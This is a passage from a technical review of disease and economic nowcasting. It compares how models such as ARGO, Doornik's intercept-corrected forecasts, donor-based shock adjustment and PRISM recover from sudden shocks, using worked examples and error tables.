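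### Explanations other than reweighting

Level correction alone would produce a correction one week after a jump. When ARGO estimated the rate for the week ending 9 May 2009 in the replay, its most recent lag was already the first high ILI rate. Suppose a model of this kind puts a weight of 0.8 on last week's rate and 0.2 on a flat search signal, both on the logit scale. If the rate jumps from 1.5% to 2.5% and stays there, the estimate is 1.0 percentage points too low in the first week and about 0.24 too low in the second, with no change in the weights. Doornik's regression, whose coefficients stayed fixed, also took one week to catch up with the same outbreak.

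The weights may well have moved too, since unusual search volumes have high leverage. But searches were not an obviously better guide than history, since the original Google Flu Trends stayed low that spring. ARGO's larger weight on searches may have worked partly because heavy news coverage drove up searches just as doctor visits rose. In 2012–13, the same model erred because searches rose faster than illness.

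The published evidence for the shift is a heat map of the model's coefficients, with a row for each predictor and a column for each week. It shows when a search term enters the model, but its colour scale ends at 0.1, so a fall in the coefficient on last week's rate from 0.8 to 0.6 would not change the colour. The map also doesn't show how much each predictor contributes to the estimate. If searches double while their coefficients stay the same, they contribute more to the estimate without any reweighting.

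The peak-timing result for 2012–13 has a similar weakness. A persistence forecast, which repeats last week's rate and has no weights to adjust, always peaks exactly one week late. ARGO also missed the peak by one week, which was better than the other search models but no better than persistence. ARGO did better on weekly changes, where its correlation with the actual changes that season was 0.53, compared with 0.13 for persistence and 0.01 for the regression on three lags. ARGO was therefore doing more than copying last week's rate, but the correlations do not show whether the extra information came from the searches or from changes in their weights.

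The one-week recovery also depends on the replay's assumption that each CDC figure is available after one week. Yang and colleagues give the actual delay as one to three weeks. With a two-week delay, which was about normal in 2009, the figure for the week ending 2 May could first affect the estimate for the week ending 16 May. With a three-week delay, it could first affect the estimate for the week ending 23 May. The delay limits both level correction and reweighting. Current searches could still have raised the estimate earlier, but only through weights from before the outbreak.

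### A test with frozen weights

The missing comparison is between ARGO and a copy of itself whose weights stop changing just before the shock. For 2009 it would work as follows:

1. Fit ARGO on the 104 weeks that end on 25 April 2009 and save the coefficients.
2. From then on, give two copies of the model the same new ILI rates and search volumes. One keeps the saved coefficients, and the other refits every week.
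3. Compare their errors week by week.

As in a simulation, any difference comes from reweighting. If the frozen copy recovers just as fast, the changes in the weights were incidental.

The change in the estimate from one week to the next also splits into two parts:

change in estimate = old weights × change in inputs + change in weights × new inputs

Suppose last week's rate and a search signal are both 2, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The next week they rise to 3 and 4, and a refit changes the weights to 0.6 and 0.4. The estimate rises from 2.0 to 3.4. With the old weights it would have been 3.2, so new data account for 1.2 of the increase and new weights for 0.2. ARGO's heat map would show none of this reweighting, because all four weights exceed 0.1.

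A third copy could refit the coefficients but keep λ fixed, to show how much of the change comes from the choice of penalty. Replays should also include each CDC figure only from its actual publication date. Freezing the weights at many ordinary dates would show whether weekly refitting adds error when nothing has changed. Yang and colleagues have published software for ARGO, so other researchers could run these tests.

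Changing the window length is a less direct test because it also changes how noisy the weights are. Preis and Moat compared four window lengths, but a surge that lasts a few weeks barely affects their median errors over almost four years.

### Better signals in later versions

Later versions of ARGO changed its data and structure more than its speed. *Using electronic health records and Internet search information for accurate influenza forecasting* (Yang, Santillana and colleagues, 2017) added three measures of flu-related visits from athenahealth, a company that manages medical records. These figures arrive on the Monday after each week ends, before the CDC's. In a test covering July 2013 to February 2015, using the CDC figures available at the time, the model's root mean squared error was 69% below that of persistence for the current week and 51% to 57% below it for forecasts one to three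 weeks ahead. The current-week estimates identified the timing and size of the seasonal peaks.

News coverage should inflate a signal based on doctor visits less than one based on searches, since searching takes less effort than seeing a doctor. But the test period contained no surge like those of 2009 or 2012–13, so the results cannot show whether using health records speeds up recovery.

Timing peaks accurately does not require fast reweighting either. In *Combining Search, Social Media, and Traditional Data Sources to Improve Influenza Surveillance*, Santillana, Nguyen and colleagues (2015) combined estimates from Google searches, Google Flu Trends, Twitter posts, health records and volunteers' symptom reports. They started with 31 weeks of training data and added each new week, so a new week tended to count for less as the set grew. The combined estimate still placed both peaks of the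 2014–15 season in the correct week and the 2013–14 peak one week late. Its root mean squared error was 0.176 points, against 0.501 for a model based on past ILI rates alone. In these seasons, having several signals that tracked illness well seems to have mattered more than revising their weights quickly.

### Regions and states

The regional version, ARGO2, corrects its level by starting from last week's published rate and adding a predicted change. It predicts that change from the previous week's change and from the differences between last week's rate and two estimates, the regional search estimate and the national ARGO estimate. The formula also shrinks the effect of these inputs. An inflated search signal can still raise the estimate, but the formula starts from last week's published rate regardless.

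Ning and colleagues tested ARGO2 on the ten regions from 2009 to 2018. The table gives average mean squared errors for the two shocks and for 2017–18, persistence's worst season after the 2009 outbreak.

| Period | ARGO2 | Past rates of all ten regions | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 outbreak | 0.628 | 0.832 | 0.961 |
| 2012–13 | 0.240 | 0.285 | 0.317 |
| 2017–18 | 0.278 | 0.505 | 0.669 |

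ARGO2 reduced the error in all three periods, but least in 2012–13, when the search signal was misleading. The 2017–18 result is the strongest evidence because the researchers had fixed the method's design in December 2016, although the weights continued to change every week. In the 2024 rerun, national ARGO had a root mean squared error of 0.179 points in 2017–18, against 0.556 for persistence. A search-based model can thus follow a steep rise in flu closely when searches remain a good guide to illness. These results provide little evidence of how fast the weights could have changed if the signal had failed.

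Some state-level models were designed to react faster. *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States leveraging Internet-based data* (Lu, Hattab and colleagues, 2019) fitted ARGO to 37 states and gave the latest four weeks double weight. This raises those weeks' share of the total weight in a 104-week window from 3.8% to 7.4%, so the model reacts only modestly faster in ordinary weeks. A second model estimated each state's rate from those of other states. The combined system, ARGONet, used whichever model had the lower error over the last one, two or three weeks, with the number of weeks chosen separately for each state.

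This rule can move all the weight from one model to the other after a single bad week. From September 2014 to May 2017, it gave a lower root mean squared error than ARGO alone in all but eight states. Lu and colleagues found that ARGONet was seldom the most accurate of the three but usually first or second, so switching mainly prevented large failures. For the states, they had only the revised CDC figures, which make recent errors look more reliable than they would have been at the time.

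Across 111 combinations of state and season from 2012 to 2015, ARGO had a lower root mean squared error than a model based only on past rates in 83 cases, but a lower percentage error in only 47. They infer that ARGO was the more accurate model only when flu was high. Both models refitted their weights every week, so ARGO's lower accuracy when flu was low probably comes from noise in the external signals, or from having more weights to estimate, rather than from reweighting itself.

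Despite its fast switching, ARGONet did worse than persistence in a large proportion of states, according to *Use Internet search data to accurately track state level influenza epidemics* (Yang, Ning and Kou, 2021). The paper's own model, ARGOX, extends the regional approach and, for most states, starts from a joint analysis of state, regional and national data. It keeps the two-year window and has no rule for rapid switching. Over the same 37 states and three seasons, its mean squared error was 0.269, against 0.418 for ARGONet. From October 2014 to March 2020, ARGOX beat persistence in all 51 areas studied, with an average error 28% lower.

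### Peak timing in Latin America

*Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance* (2019), which has the largest count of peaks, applied ARGO to eight Latin American countries from 2012 to 2016. ARGO estimated the number of samples that laboratories processed from patients with flu-like symptoms. In six countries, it had a lower error than a model based on the previous 52 weeks of flu data, with reductions of 33% in Brazil and 24% in Mexico. It brought no improvement in Uruguay, where many weekly figures were missing, or in Bolivia.

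| Timing of the estimated peak | ARGO | Past flu data only |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 5 | 2 |
| In the correct week | 10 | 7 |
| Late | 24 | 30 |

Adding search data reduced late peaks from 30 to 24 out of 39, so ARGO was still late for most peaks. It did better at the start of outbreaks, placing 23 of 39 onsets in the correct week or earlier, compared with 16 for the model without search data. Both models refitted their weights every week, so the improvement came from adding the search data.

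## Correcting the forecast level without changing the weights

The 2009 outbreak comes close to providing the missing test with frozen weights. Doornik's autoregression, a regression of the ILI rate on its own past values, caught up with the April jump within one or two weeks while its coefficients stayed fixed. ARGO's one-week correction in the same outbreak was no faster. Recent outcomes may therefore help a forecast recover more than new weights do.

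### How fixed coefficients absorb a jump

Leaving out the constant, the calendar effects and the adjustments for outliers, Doornik's regression on data up to June 2007 was

logit(rate in week *t*) = 0.864 × logit(rate in week *t* − 1) + 0.141 × [logit(rate in week *t* − 2) − logit(rate in week *t* − 6)]

Suppose the rate jumps and stays at its new level. One week later, the first term carries 86% of the jump into the forecast, measured on the logit scale. The two-week lag adds the other 14% a week after that, so the forecast has caught up. In the sixth week, the high rate enters the six-week lag, which has a negative coefficient, and the forecast falls back to 86% of the jump. If the rate rose from 1.5% to 2.5%, the forecast is then about 0.17 percentage points too low, and it stays there until someone changes the coefficients.

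### Adding the signal's change to the last known rate

Doornik also repaired Google's estimates without touching the weights inside them. When official figures are two weeks late, the formula is

corrected forecast for week *t* = ILI rate in week *t* − 2 + (Google estimate for week *t* − Google estimate for week *t* − 2)

The corrected forecast is the last official rate plus the change in the signal since that week. Suppose the last official rate is 3.0%, and Google's estimate was 1.5% for that week and is 1.8% for the current week. Google's estimate rose by 0.3 percentage points, so the corrected forecast is 3.0 + 0.3 = 3.3%.

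Doornik applied the formula to logits for the published results, so the forecast changes by roughly the same proportion as the signal. Google's estimate has risen by a fifth, so the forecast also rises by about a fifth, to 3.6%. This version suits a signal that understates both the level and the changes by the same factor.

The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points. Where a cell has two figures, they are for forecasts one and two weeks ahead.

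| Forecast | July 2007 to May 2008 | October 2008 to June 2009 | Nine weeks from July 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's original model | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.80 or 1.30 |
| Original model, corrected | 0.29, 0.38 | 0.32, 0.38 | 0.21, 0.39 |
| Google's revised model | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Revised model, corrected | 0.25, 0.38 | 0.21, 0.25 | 0.23, 0.44 |
| Autoregression | 0.22, 0.36 | 0.32, 0.41 | 0.55, 0.84 |
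| Equal average of the two rows above | 0.17, 0.26 | 0.25, 0.31 | 0.39, 0.66 |

Doornik gives two errors for Google's original model in the last nine weeks, 1.30 in one table and 0.80 in another. The correction at least halves either figure. For forecasts two weeks ahead, it lowers the error to 0.39, almost the same as the 0.38 of Google's revised model. Google calculated the revised figures for those weeks afterwards, using weights trained partly on data from the pandemic. That summer, anyone with the two published series could have forecast about as accurately as Google's retrained model later did.

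Correcting the revised model helped less, because that model had no large lasting error left to remove. One week ahead, the correction reduced the error in all three periods. Two weeks ahead, it reduced the error only in the middle period and increased it in the other two, from 0.33 to 0.38 in 2007–08 and from 0.38 to 0.44 in the summer of 2009.

None of these averages measures recovery time. The middle period covers 37 weeks, most of them before the outbreak, and the last period starts more than two months after the jump.

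### Equal weights and one annual refit

The last row of the table averages the corrected revised model and the autoregression with equal weights (on the logit scale). In 2007–08 the average was more accurate than either forecast alone. From October 2008 its accuracy fell between theirs, and in the last nine weeks its one-week error was 0.39, well above the corrected Google forecast's 0.23. Averaging limited the effect of the autoregression's errors but lost much of the better forecast's advantage.

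Another average did better in the year of the outbreak. Doornik built a regression on search terms alone, chosen from 18 for symptoms, remedies and holiday topics such as "kids camp", and corrected its level in the same way. Averaged equally with the autoregression, it had errors of 0.22 and 0.25 from October 2008 to June 2009. A single regression that estimated weights on past rates and search terms together had errors of 0.31 and 0.38. Level correction with equal weights therefore had smaller errors than annually estimated weights, but the two approaches also selected different search terms.

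Doornik's results show reweighting directly in one case. When the original Google estimate was added to the autoregression as a predictor, its coefficient fell by more than half, from 0.132 on data up to June 2008 to 0.054 on data up to June 2009. In the added year, Google's estimates were too high in November and December and too low from late April. But an annual refit in June could not have helped in early May, and the autoregression had already caught up by then.

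### Intercept correction and its cost in noise

Rearranging the formula shows what the correction does:

corrected forecast for week *t* = Google estimate for week *t* + (ILI rate − Google estimate) in week *t* − 2

The forecaster adds the latest known error in the signal to the signal's current value. Economists call this an intercept correction, because it shifts the constant in a model and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. Liu and Vasnev correct an average forecast in the same way, but add only a fraction of the latest error.

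Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, analysed the method for systems of economic equations. If the constant shifts once, before the forecast is made, adding the latest error to every later forecast removes the bias. If the trend has changed too, some bias remains.

The latest error also contains that period's noise, which the correction copies into the forecast. For a shift of size δ and independent noise of variance σ², the expected squared error one step ahead is σ² + δ² without the correction and 2σ² with it. The correction therefore reduces the expected squared error only if the shift is larger than one standard deviation of the noise.

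Averaging the last four errors reduces the added noise variance from σ² to σ²/4, but one period after the break, three of those errors still come from before it, so three quarters of the bias remains. At that point, the latest error alone is the better correction for shifts above about 1.15σ. After four periods, the average is better for a shift of any size. The same trade-off between short and long windows arises when estimating weights, but here the forecaster estimates only one number.

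Google's errors were correlated from week to week. With γ set to 1, Liu and Vasnev's formula shows that adding the full error helps only if errors separated by the publication delay have a correlation above 0.5. Doornik's figures for the revised model in 2007–08 imply a correlation of about 0.7 between errors one week apart and 0.3 between errors two weeks apart. That explains why the same correction helped one week ahead and hurt two weeks ahead.

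Clements and Hendry tested intercept corrections on UK wages, prices and unemployment. They estimated their model once, on data up to the end of 1979, and forecast to early 1993, a period in which the long-run relation between wages and prices shifted. The table gives the root mean squared error for wages, in approximate percentage points, calculated from their reported bias and standard deviation.

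| Quarters ahead | No correction | Latest error | Average of last four errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 9.6 | 12.6 | 9.0 |

At three years ahead, adding the latest error cut the bias from 8.9 to 3.2 points but raised the standard deviation from 3.7 to 12.2, so the forecast became worse overall. The model uses each quarter's forecast to produce the next, so noise from the added error accumulates. A nowcast only one or two steps ahead largely avoids this.

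*Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems* (Hendry, 2005) supplied the theory that Doornik applied to flu. Many economic models pull a variable back towards a long-run relation with other variables, and they keep pulling towards the old relation after it shifts. Hendry's remedy is to forecast from the differenced model, which starts from the latest change and adds the effect of recent changes in the predictors. Differencing removes the constant and the old equilibrium. In theory, the differenced model's forecast is wrong for the period in which the break happens but unbiased from the next one.

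Hendry's example is UK demand for money after a 1984 law allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts. A model that ignored this interest predicted a large fall in money holdings during their largest sustained rise on record. Over 20 quarters, its one-quarter-ahead forecasts had a root mean squared error of 4.9%, and differencing the model cut that to 1.8%. This protection against a break adds error if the model turns out to be sound. When Hendry differenced a model that used the right interest rate, the error rose from 1.14% to 1.79%.

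According to Hendry, updating the parameters after such a shift would drive the coefficient on the old equilibrium to zero, which leaves a model in differences. On this account, reweighting would eventually produce much the same forecast as level correction, but more slowly.

Corrections based on the latest observation are vulnerable to errors in that observation. If CDC later raises the last known ILI rate by 0.6 points, the error in the original figure alone made the forecast in levels 0.6 points too low. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2015), in *Robust approaches to forecasting*, derived the bias and variance of several such methods when the latest data contain measurement errors, one-off disturbances or lasting shifts. The forecaster has to decide from very little evidence which of these has occurred.

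*The value of robust statistical forecasts in the COVID-19 pandemic* describes the short-term forecasts of cases and deaths that Doornik, Hendry and Jennifer Castle began publishing on 20 March 2020. They designed their methods to adapt to abrupt changes, including changes in testing and definitions. Their 2020 paper, *Short-term forecasting of the coronavirus pandemic*, reports that their forecasts were better than those from some epidemiological models early in the pandemic.

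### Borrowing the size of a shock from earlier episodes

An intercept correction cannot begin until the forecaster has seen at least one outcome from after the shock. Lin and Eck (2020), in *Minimizing post-shock forecasting error through aggregation of outside information*, proposed a way to act sooner, by estimating the size of the shock from similar episodes in other series or earlier years. Wang and Eck (2026), in *postshock*, turned the idea into a software package. Its main steps are:

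1. Choose past episodes, called donors, in which a comparable shock occurred and the outcome is known.
2. Fit a time-series model to each donor, with an extra term for the period after the shock. The coefficient on that term is the donor's shock effect.
3. Average the effects, either equally or with more weight on donors whose conditions before the shock resemble the current ones.
4. Add the average to an ordinary forecast of the target series.

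The weights in step 3 apply to past shocks, so the weights inside the ordinary forecast stay the same.

Suppose shock effects have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of *s*, and the forecaster measures *n* independent donor effects exactly. Without an adjustment, the shock adds μ² + *s*² to the expected squared error. Adding the donor average to the forecast changes this to *s*² + *s*²/*n*. The adjustment therefore helps on average if μ is larger than *s*/√*n*, which is 0.45*s* for five donors, but it cannot remove the *s*² caused by differences between shocks. In a simulated example with 40 donors, Lin and Eck estimated an effect of 10.22 when the true effect was 9.21, so the adjustment removed most of the error.

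Wang and Eck illustrate the method with the share price of the oil company ConocoPhillips on 9 March 2020, when oil supply and demand were disrupted at the same time. They used four donor episodes from 2008 and one from 2014. The ordinary forecast was $44.73 and the actual price was $34.07. Adjusting the forecast by an equal average of the donor effects gave $39.75, and matching on market conditions gave $39.11. Each adjustment removed about half of the error.

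Treating supply and demand shocks as separate and adding their effects gave $33.18. Multiplying each effect by 0.9 gave $34.33, within 26 cents of the actual price, but Wang and Eck chose that multiplier rather than estimating it. They present these examples to demonstrate the software, not to show that donor adjustment generally improves forecasts.

The choice of donors can matter more than the method of weighting them. Wang and Eck also forecast the variance of returns on a fund of US financial shares for the day after the 2016 presidential election. When they matched donors on market conditions, their forecast was 0.23 thousandths using three earlier US elections and 1.52 thousandths using the 2012 election and two episodes around the Brexit vote. The squared return that day, a noisy measure of variance, was 1.75 thousandths.

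Donor adjustment requires a known date for the shock, comparable completed episodes, and matching data available at the time of the forecast. A flu forecaster in April 2009 would have struggled to meet these conditions, since Doornik's weekly ILI data began in 1999 and contained no earlier pandemic. The package also adds the same amount at every horizon, so it cannot represent a shock that builds up or fades.

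The financial crisis was an obvious source of corrections for economic forecasts in 2020. Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2020), in *Forecasting the Covid-19 Recession and Recovery*, adjusted growth forecasts by an amount similar to the errors their models had made during that crisis and the recovery from it. In VoxEU's *Forecasting Covid-19 recession and recovery*, they report that models' performance in the earlier recession was informative "at least for 2020Q1". French electricity forecasters drew on Italy's lockdown, which had started earlier.

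### Two flu studies that combined both routes

The error reductions of 16.0% to 52.7% that Preis and Moat found depended on the length of the training window. The median errors show which length did best:

| Training window (weeks) | Median error without searches | Median error with searches |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.137 | 0.082 |
| 8 | 0.094 | 0.069 |
| 16 | 0.095 | 0.075 |
| 32 | 0.095 | 0.067 |

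The 32-week window did best with searches, and the 8-week window was almost as good. Beyond four weeks, neither longer nor shorter windows were consistently better, so the results give little support to very fast reweighting in typical weeks.

Preis and Moat's procedure also reselected the form of the model each week, including how many times to difference the data. With one round of differencing, the forecast starts from last week's rate and adds the estimated search coefficient times the change in the signal, along with any other terms. This is Doornik's formula with an estimated weight in place of 1. Some of the adaptation could therefore have come from switching to a model that corrects its own level and some from changing the search coefficient, but Preis and Moat do not separate the two effects.

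Kandula and Shaman's random forest used the latest three weeks of ILI rates and four weeks of Google estimates, including the current week's. It reduced Google's mean squared error by 44%, excluding 2012–13, the season of the signal surge. For that season, the paper's summary reports an 80% reduction, but its detailed results show a fall from 5.753 to 0.617, or 89%.

Either figure overstates how well the correction worked. In 2012–13, a time-series model that used only past ILI rates had a mean squared error of 0.431, and the corrected search estimate's error was still 43% higher. (The paper labels the comparison as CDC's provisional rates, but the values match its one-week-ahead forecasts from past rates.) In the other four seasons, the corrected estimate did better than past rates alone, with a mean squared error of 0.215 against 0.301.

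A random forest also limits the damage from a signal surge without using either route, even before it has learned anything from the surge. Each tree sorts a new case into a group of past cases and predicts their average outcome. A record-high Google estimate falls into the same group as the highest earlier ones, so the forecast cannot exceed the highest flu rate in the training data. In a target surge, the same limit would keep the forecast too low if flu rose above all earlier rates.

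### Lasting jumps and misleading signals

Doornik's formula corrects the forecast for a lasting gap between the signal and the official ILI rate, but it handles a temporary surge in the signal poorly. The table shows errors in two invented cases with a two-week publication delay. In the lasting jump, the ILI rate rises from 3% to 5% while the signal stays at 3%. In the signal surge, the ILI rate stays at 5% while the signal rises from 5% to 8% for four weeks. The last column uses the signal's change multiplied by 0.2.

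| Week | Lasting jump, signal alone | Lasting jump, corrected | Signal surge, signal alone | Signal surge, corrected | Signal surge, corrected, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 | +3 | +3 | +0.6 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | +3 | +3 | +0.6 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 0 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −0.6 |
| 6 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −0.6 |
| 7 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the jump, the corrected forecast recovers as soon as the first high rate is published, and no change in weights could have made it recover sooner. The surge causes two bursts of error in the corrected forecast, one when the signal rises and another when it falls back. The corrected forecast has fewer bad weeks than the raw signal only if the surge lasts more than twice the publication delay.

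A lower weight on the signal's change would shrink both bursts, but a forecaster who learns the weight from errors can shrink only the second. The error for week 1 becomes known in week 3, and by then the level correction has brought the forecast back to 5%. The new weight matters in weeks 5 and 6, when the signal drops. As before, the lower weight also slows the response to real outbreaks.

Google's flu estimates failed in two ways in 2012–13. They had already been too high for most of the previous year, and a level correction can remove a steady overstatement without new weights. During the winter surge, changes in the signal had also stopped matching changes in illness. Adding the last known error cannot fix that, so the forecaster has to give the signal less weight until it tracks flu again.

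## What external signals added during COVID-19

Until the first official figure after a shock comes out, only an external signal can move the forecast towards the new level. Giving the signal more weight helps only if the signal contains information that the past data lack.

### Five signals tested one at a time

McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, forecast new US cases 7 to 21 days ahead, from 9 June to 31 December 2020. Their basic model was an autoregression with three history terms: the current case rate and the rates one and two weeks earlier, each averaged over seven days. They then added the same three lags of one external signal at a time:

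- the share of outpatient visits with confirmed COVID-19, from medical insurance claims
- the share of visits for COVID-like symptoms, from the same claims
- the share of visits for such symptoms, from other insurers' claims
- the estimated share of people who knew someone ill in their community, from a survey run with Facebook
- the volume of Google searches about loss of smell or taste

All of these signals should change before, or at about the same time as, a positive test enters the official count. The forecasts covered 306 hospital referral regions, groups of counties that share hospitals. McDonald and colleagues refitted every model each day on the latest 21 days, using only data available on the forecast date, except for the search signal. They also refitted the autoregression without signals each day, so the comparison measures what each signal added, not what reweighting added.

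The researchers scored the forecasts with the weighted interval score, which penalises ranges that are too wide or that miss the outcome. The best models scored about 20% better than a persistence forecast at short horizons and about 10% better at 21 days. Part of that improvement came from the autoregression alone, so the signals contributed less than these figures. Confirmed visits and the second set of claims helped most at short horizons, and the survey helped most at long ones. When the researchers replaced each signal with random draws from its own history, the improvement from adding signals almost disappeared, so the gains came from information in the signals.

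Rerunning the forecasts with revised data would have made scores look up to 10% better and changed the ranking of the signals. The symptom measures from the two sets of claims performed about equally well on revised data, but with the data available at the time, one of them barely improved on the autoregression because its early values were later revised so much.

### Smaller gains when cases were rising

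Most of these signals helped more when cases were flat or falling than when they were rising, which is when forecasters need them most. McDonald and colleagues classed a region as rising if its cases had grown by at least 25% in a week, and as falling if they had dropped by more than 20%. All the models did worse in rising periods, when their median forecasts tended to be too low. In those periods, some claims-based forecasts were much worse than the autoregression, and only the search signal beat it on average.

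A likely reason is that the signals' lead over cases shrank when cases were rising, which is when it mattered. The researchers measured how closely each signal's recent movements matched later movements in cases, and found a clearer lead when cases were flat or falling.

The result for the search signal also depends on data that forecasters did not have at the time. Google began to publish the signal only in September 2020, and for the rest of the year it was at least a week late. McDonald and colleagues used it with no delay, reasoning that Google could have released it sooner. On the other hand, they set the signal to zero in the roughly two-thirds of regions where it was missing, which probably made it look less useful than it was.

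None of these scores measures recovery time, because a week of 25% growth counts as rising whether it is the first week of a wave or the fifth. The test also missed the arrival of the pandemic, since it started in June because some of the signals did not exist earlier.

Jahja and colleagues used the same five signals to estimate new infections. With case reports alone, they could estimate infections no sooner than two days after they occurred. Adding the signals reduced that delay to one day.

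### Training windows in the COVID-19 models

A 21-day window would normally make the weights very noisy. McDonald and colleagues avoided much of this noise by fitting one set of weights to all 306 regions, which gave them 6,426 examples for at most seven coefficients. Neighbouring regions resemble each other, so these examples contain less independent evidence than 6,426 unrelated ones would. But if a signal fails in only one region, its shared weight hardly changes, because that region supplies just 0.3% of the examples.

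Even with this short window, the forecast can adjust only as outcomes arrive. If the relation between a signal and later cases changes on one day, the first outcome of a seven-day forecast made under the new conditions arrives about a week later, and filling the window with such outcomes takes three more weeks. At a horizon of 21 days, replacing all the outcomes in the window takes about six weeks in total.

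The COVID-19 version of ARGO was slower. In *COVID-19 Forecasts Using Internet Search Information in the United States*, Ma and Yang (2021) forecast deaths up to four weeks ahead from recent deaths, earlier cases, the day of the week and 23 search terms. They cut the training window from the original ARGO's two years to 56 days. By the same calculation, replacing all the old examples takes nine weeks for a one-week forecast and 12 weeks for a four-week forecast. The model has up to 41 coefficients, so it relies heavily on its L1 penalty. Ma and Yang also averaged the coefficients over three days, which slightly improved accuracy but delays any change in the weights by about a day.

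The penalty could drop search terms as the pandemic went on, but could not add new ones. Ma and Yang started with 256 terms and matched each with deaths 4 to 35 days later, using data from April to June 2020. They kept the best lag for each term, and kept only the 23 terms with a correlation above 0.5. They left out the weeks before April because news coverage had driven many of the early searches. They used the same terms and lags for the rest of the study. If the usual time from first symptoms to a reported death changed in a later wave, the model would pair searches with deaths on the wrong days, and new weights could only partly correct the error.

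Ma and Yang also tried to remove misleading spikes from the search data. They replaced a value with the average of the previous three days if it was above the 99.9th percentile and more than three standard deviations above the past week's average. They chose a high threshold because they thought a sudden rise was more likely to be real than a sudden fall. If the percentile is calculated once on less than two years of daily data, only the highest day exceeds it, so the filter would leave a week-long surge almost intact.

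After June 2020, the model's national death forecasts had an average error 20% lower than a time-series baseline. Deaths follow symptoms by weeks, so searches for terms such as "loss of taste" can give earlier warning of deaths than of case counts. But the 20% is an average over more than a year, and it could come from large gains after each peak and none at the start of a wave. *COVID-19 Hospitalizations Forecasts Using Internet Search Data* (2022) adapted ARGO to forecast hospital admissions one and two weeks ahead. Because state-level searches were sparse and distorted by public fear, the paper chose its search terms from national data and used national search volumes in the state forecasts.

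### Outbreaks with late official data

External signals should be more useful when official figures take longer to arrive. Aiken, McGough and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Real-time estimation of disease activity in emerging outbreaks using internet search information*, using five outbreaks where forecasters had almost no history to learn from. They compared a model that used only the latest known case count, one that used only current Google searches, and a combination of the two. Each week they refitted the models on all the data since the outbreak began. The table gives each model's root mean squared error divided by that of the case-count model, so values below 1 are improvements.

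| Outbreak | Searches only, 1-week delay | Combined, 1-week delay | Searches only, 2-week delay | Combined, 2-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow fever, Angola | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Zika, Colombia | 1.55 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Ebola, DR Congo | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Plague, Madagascar | 1.61 | 0.94 | 1.32 | 1.02 |
| Cholera, Yemen | 4.39 | 0.94 | 2.13 | 0.93 |

When the delay rose from one week to two, the search-only model improved relative to the past-cases model in every outbreak, although its own accuracy barely changed. In Angola, its error stayed at about 18 cases a week, while the past-cases model's error rose from 18 to 63.

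Learning the weights was difficult with so little data. With a two-week delay, the combined model did worse than searches alone for yellow fever and Ebola, although it could have matched them by giving past cases no weight. For Ebola, even the search-only forecast was poor, with an error equal to 90% of the average weekly count.

Aiken and colleagues think misleading surges in searches may also explain the weak results for Ebola and cholera. News coverage of both diseases peaked early, and searches jumped with it before cases did. In a second test, which replayed the official bulletins as health authorities released them, the combined cholera forecast had exactly the same errors as the forecast from past cases. The penalty had apparently given searches no weight, which protected the forecast from misleading surges but left it with no external signal.

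The bulletins often ended with a false decline because recent cases were still missing. Aiken and colleagues show a plague bulletin from October 2017 in which cases seemed to fall sharply, while the search model correctly showed no decline. Across all 12 plague bulletins, though, the bulletins were more accurate overall. Their figure for the last reported week was off by 15% on average, compared with 39% for the combined forecast of the same week. For Zika, the combined forecast was more accurate, with an average error of 15% compared with 33% for the bulletins.

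Search terms tended to have their largest coefficients early in the outbreaks. This is consistent with external signals mattering most when there is little past data, but the early coefficients are also the least reliable because they come from very few observations.

One study of a mosquito-borne disease did measure a delay in weeks. Miller, Preis and colleagues (2022), in *Faster indicators of chikungunya incidence using Google searches*, studied Rio de Janeiro, where only half of diagnosed cases entered the official database within two weeks. In 2018, the true count passed the epidemic threshold of 104 cases a week in week 9. The three methods they compared recognised this at different times:

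| Method | Week of detection | Delay (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb that ignores the latest, incomplete weeks | 15 | 6 |
| Statistical model of reporting delays | 12 | 3 |
| The same model with Google searches | 11 | 2 |

Searches saved one week, while modelling the reporting delays, which needs no external signal, saved three. These figures come from a single epidemic, and detecting a threshold is easier than returning to normal accuracy. But searches also reduced the average error by 16% before the 2018 peak and by 15% before the 2019 peak, compared with 11% over the whole study. The error was 7% lower after the 2018 peak and 4% higher after the 2019 peak. Unlike most of the COVID-19 signals, these searches helped most while cases were rising, probably because the official counts arrived so late.

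Fast reweighting probably doesn't explain the earlier detection. Miller and colleagues gave searches a single coefficient and estimated it on all past weeks, weighting them equally. By early 2018 they had about two years of data, so a few new weeks could not have changed the coefficient much in an ordinary period. The forecast probably rose sooner because searches had risen and already had a useful weight.

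### US unemployment claims in March 2020

Economic forecasters faced an extreme target surge when the US economy shut down. Each week the Department of Labor counts new claims for unemployment benefits and publishes the total on the following Thursday. Yi, Ning and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting unemployment using Internet search data via PRISM*, estimated the current week's claims from past claims and 25 Google search terms such as "file unemployment". PRISM works in two stages:

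1. It separates up to 700 weeks of past claims into a seasonal pattern and a remainder.
2. It regresses claims on the last 52 weeks of each part and on current searches, with an L1 penalty.

The regression uses a rolling window of 156 weeks and multiplies the weight of each squared error by 0.985 for every week of age. A year-old error therefore counts 46% as much as a new one, and an error at the far end of the window counts about 10% as much. The first 18 weeks after a shock would supply only about a quarter of the evidence if they were ordinary in size.

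In the first three weeks after March 2020, PRISM's root mean squared error was 1.6 million claims, compared with about 14,000 in 2017–19. When errors are squared, one of the larger size counts as much as roughly 13,500 of the smaller. The new observations could therefore dominate the fit as soon as they entered it, and the discount factor hardly mattered.

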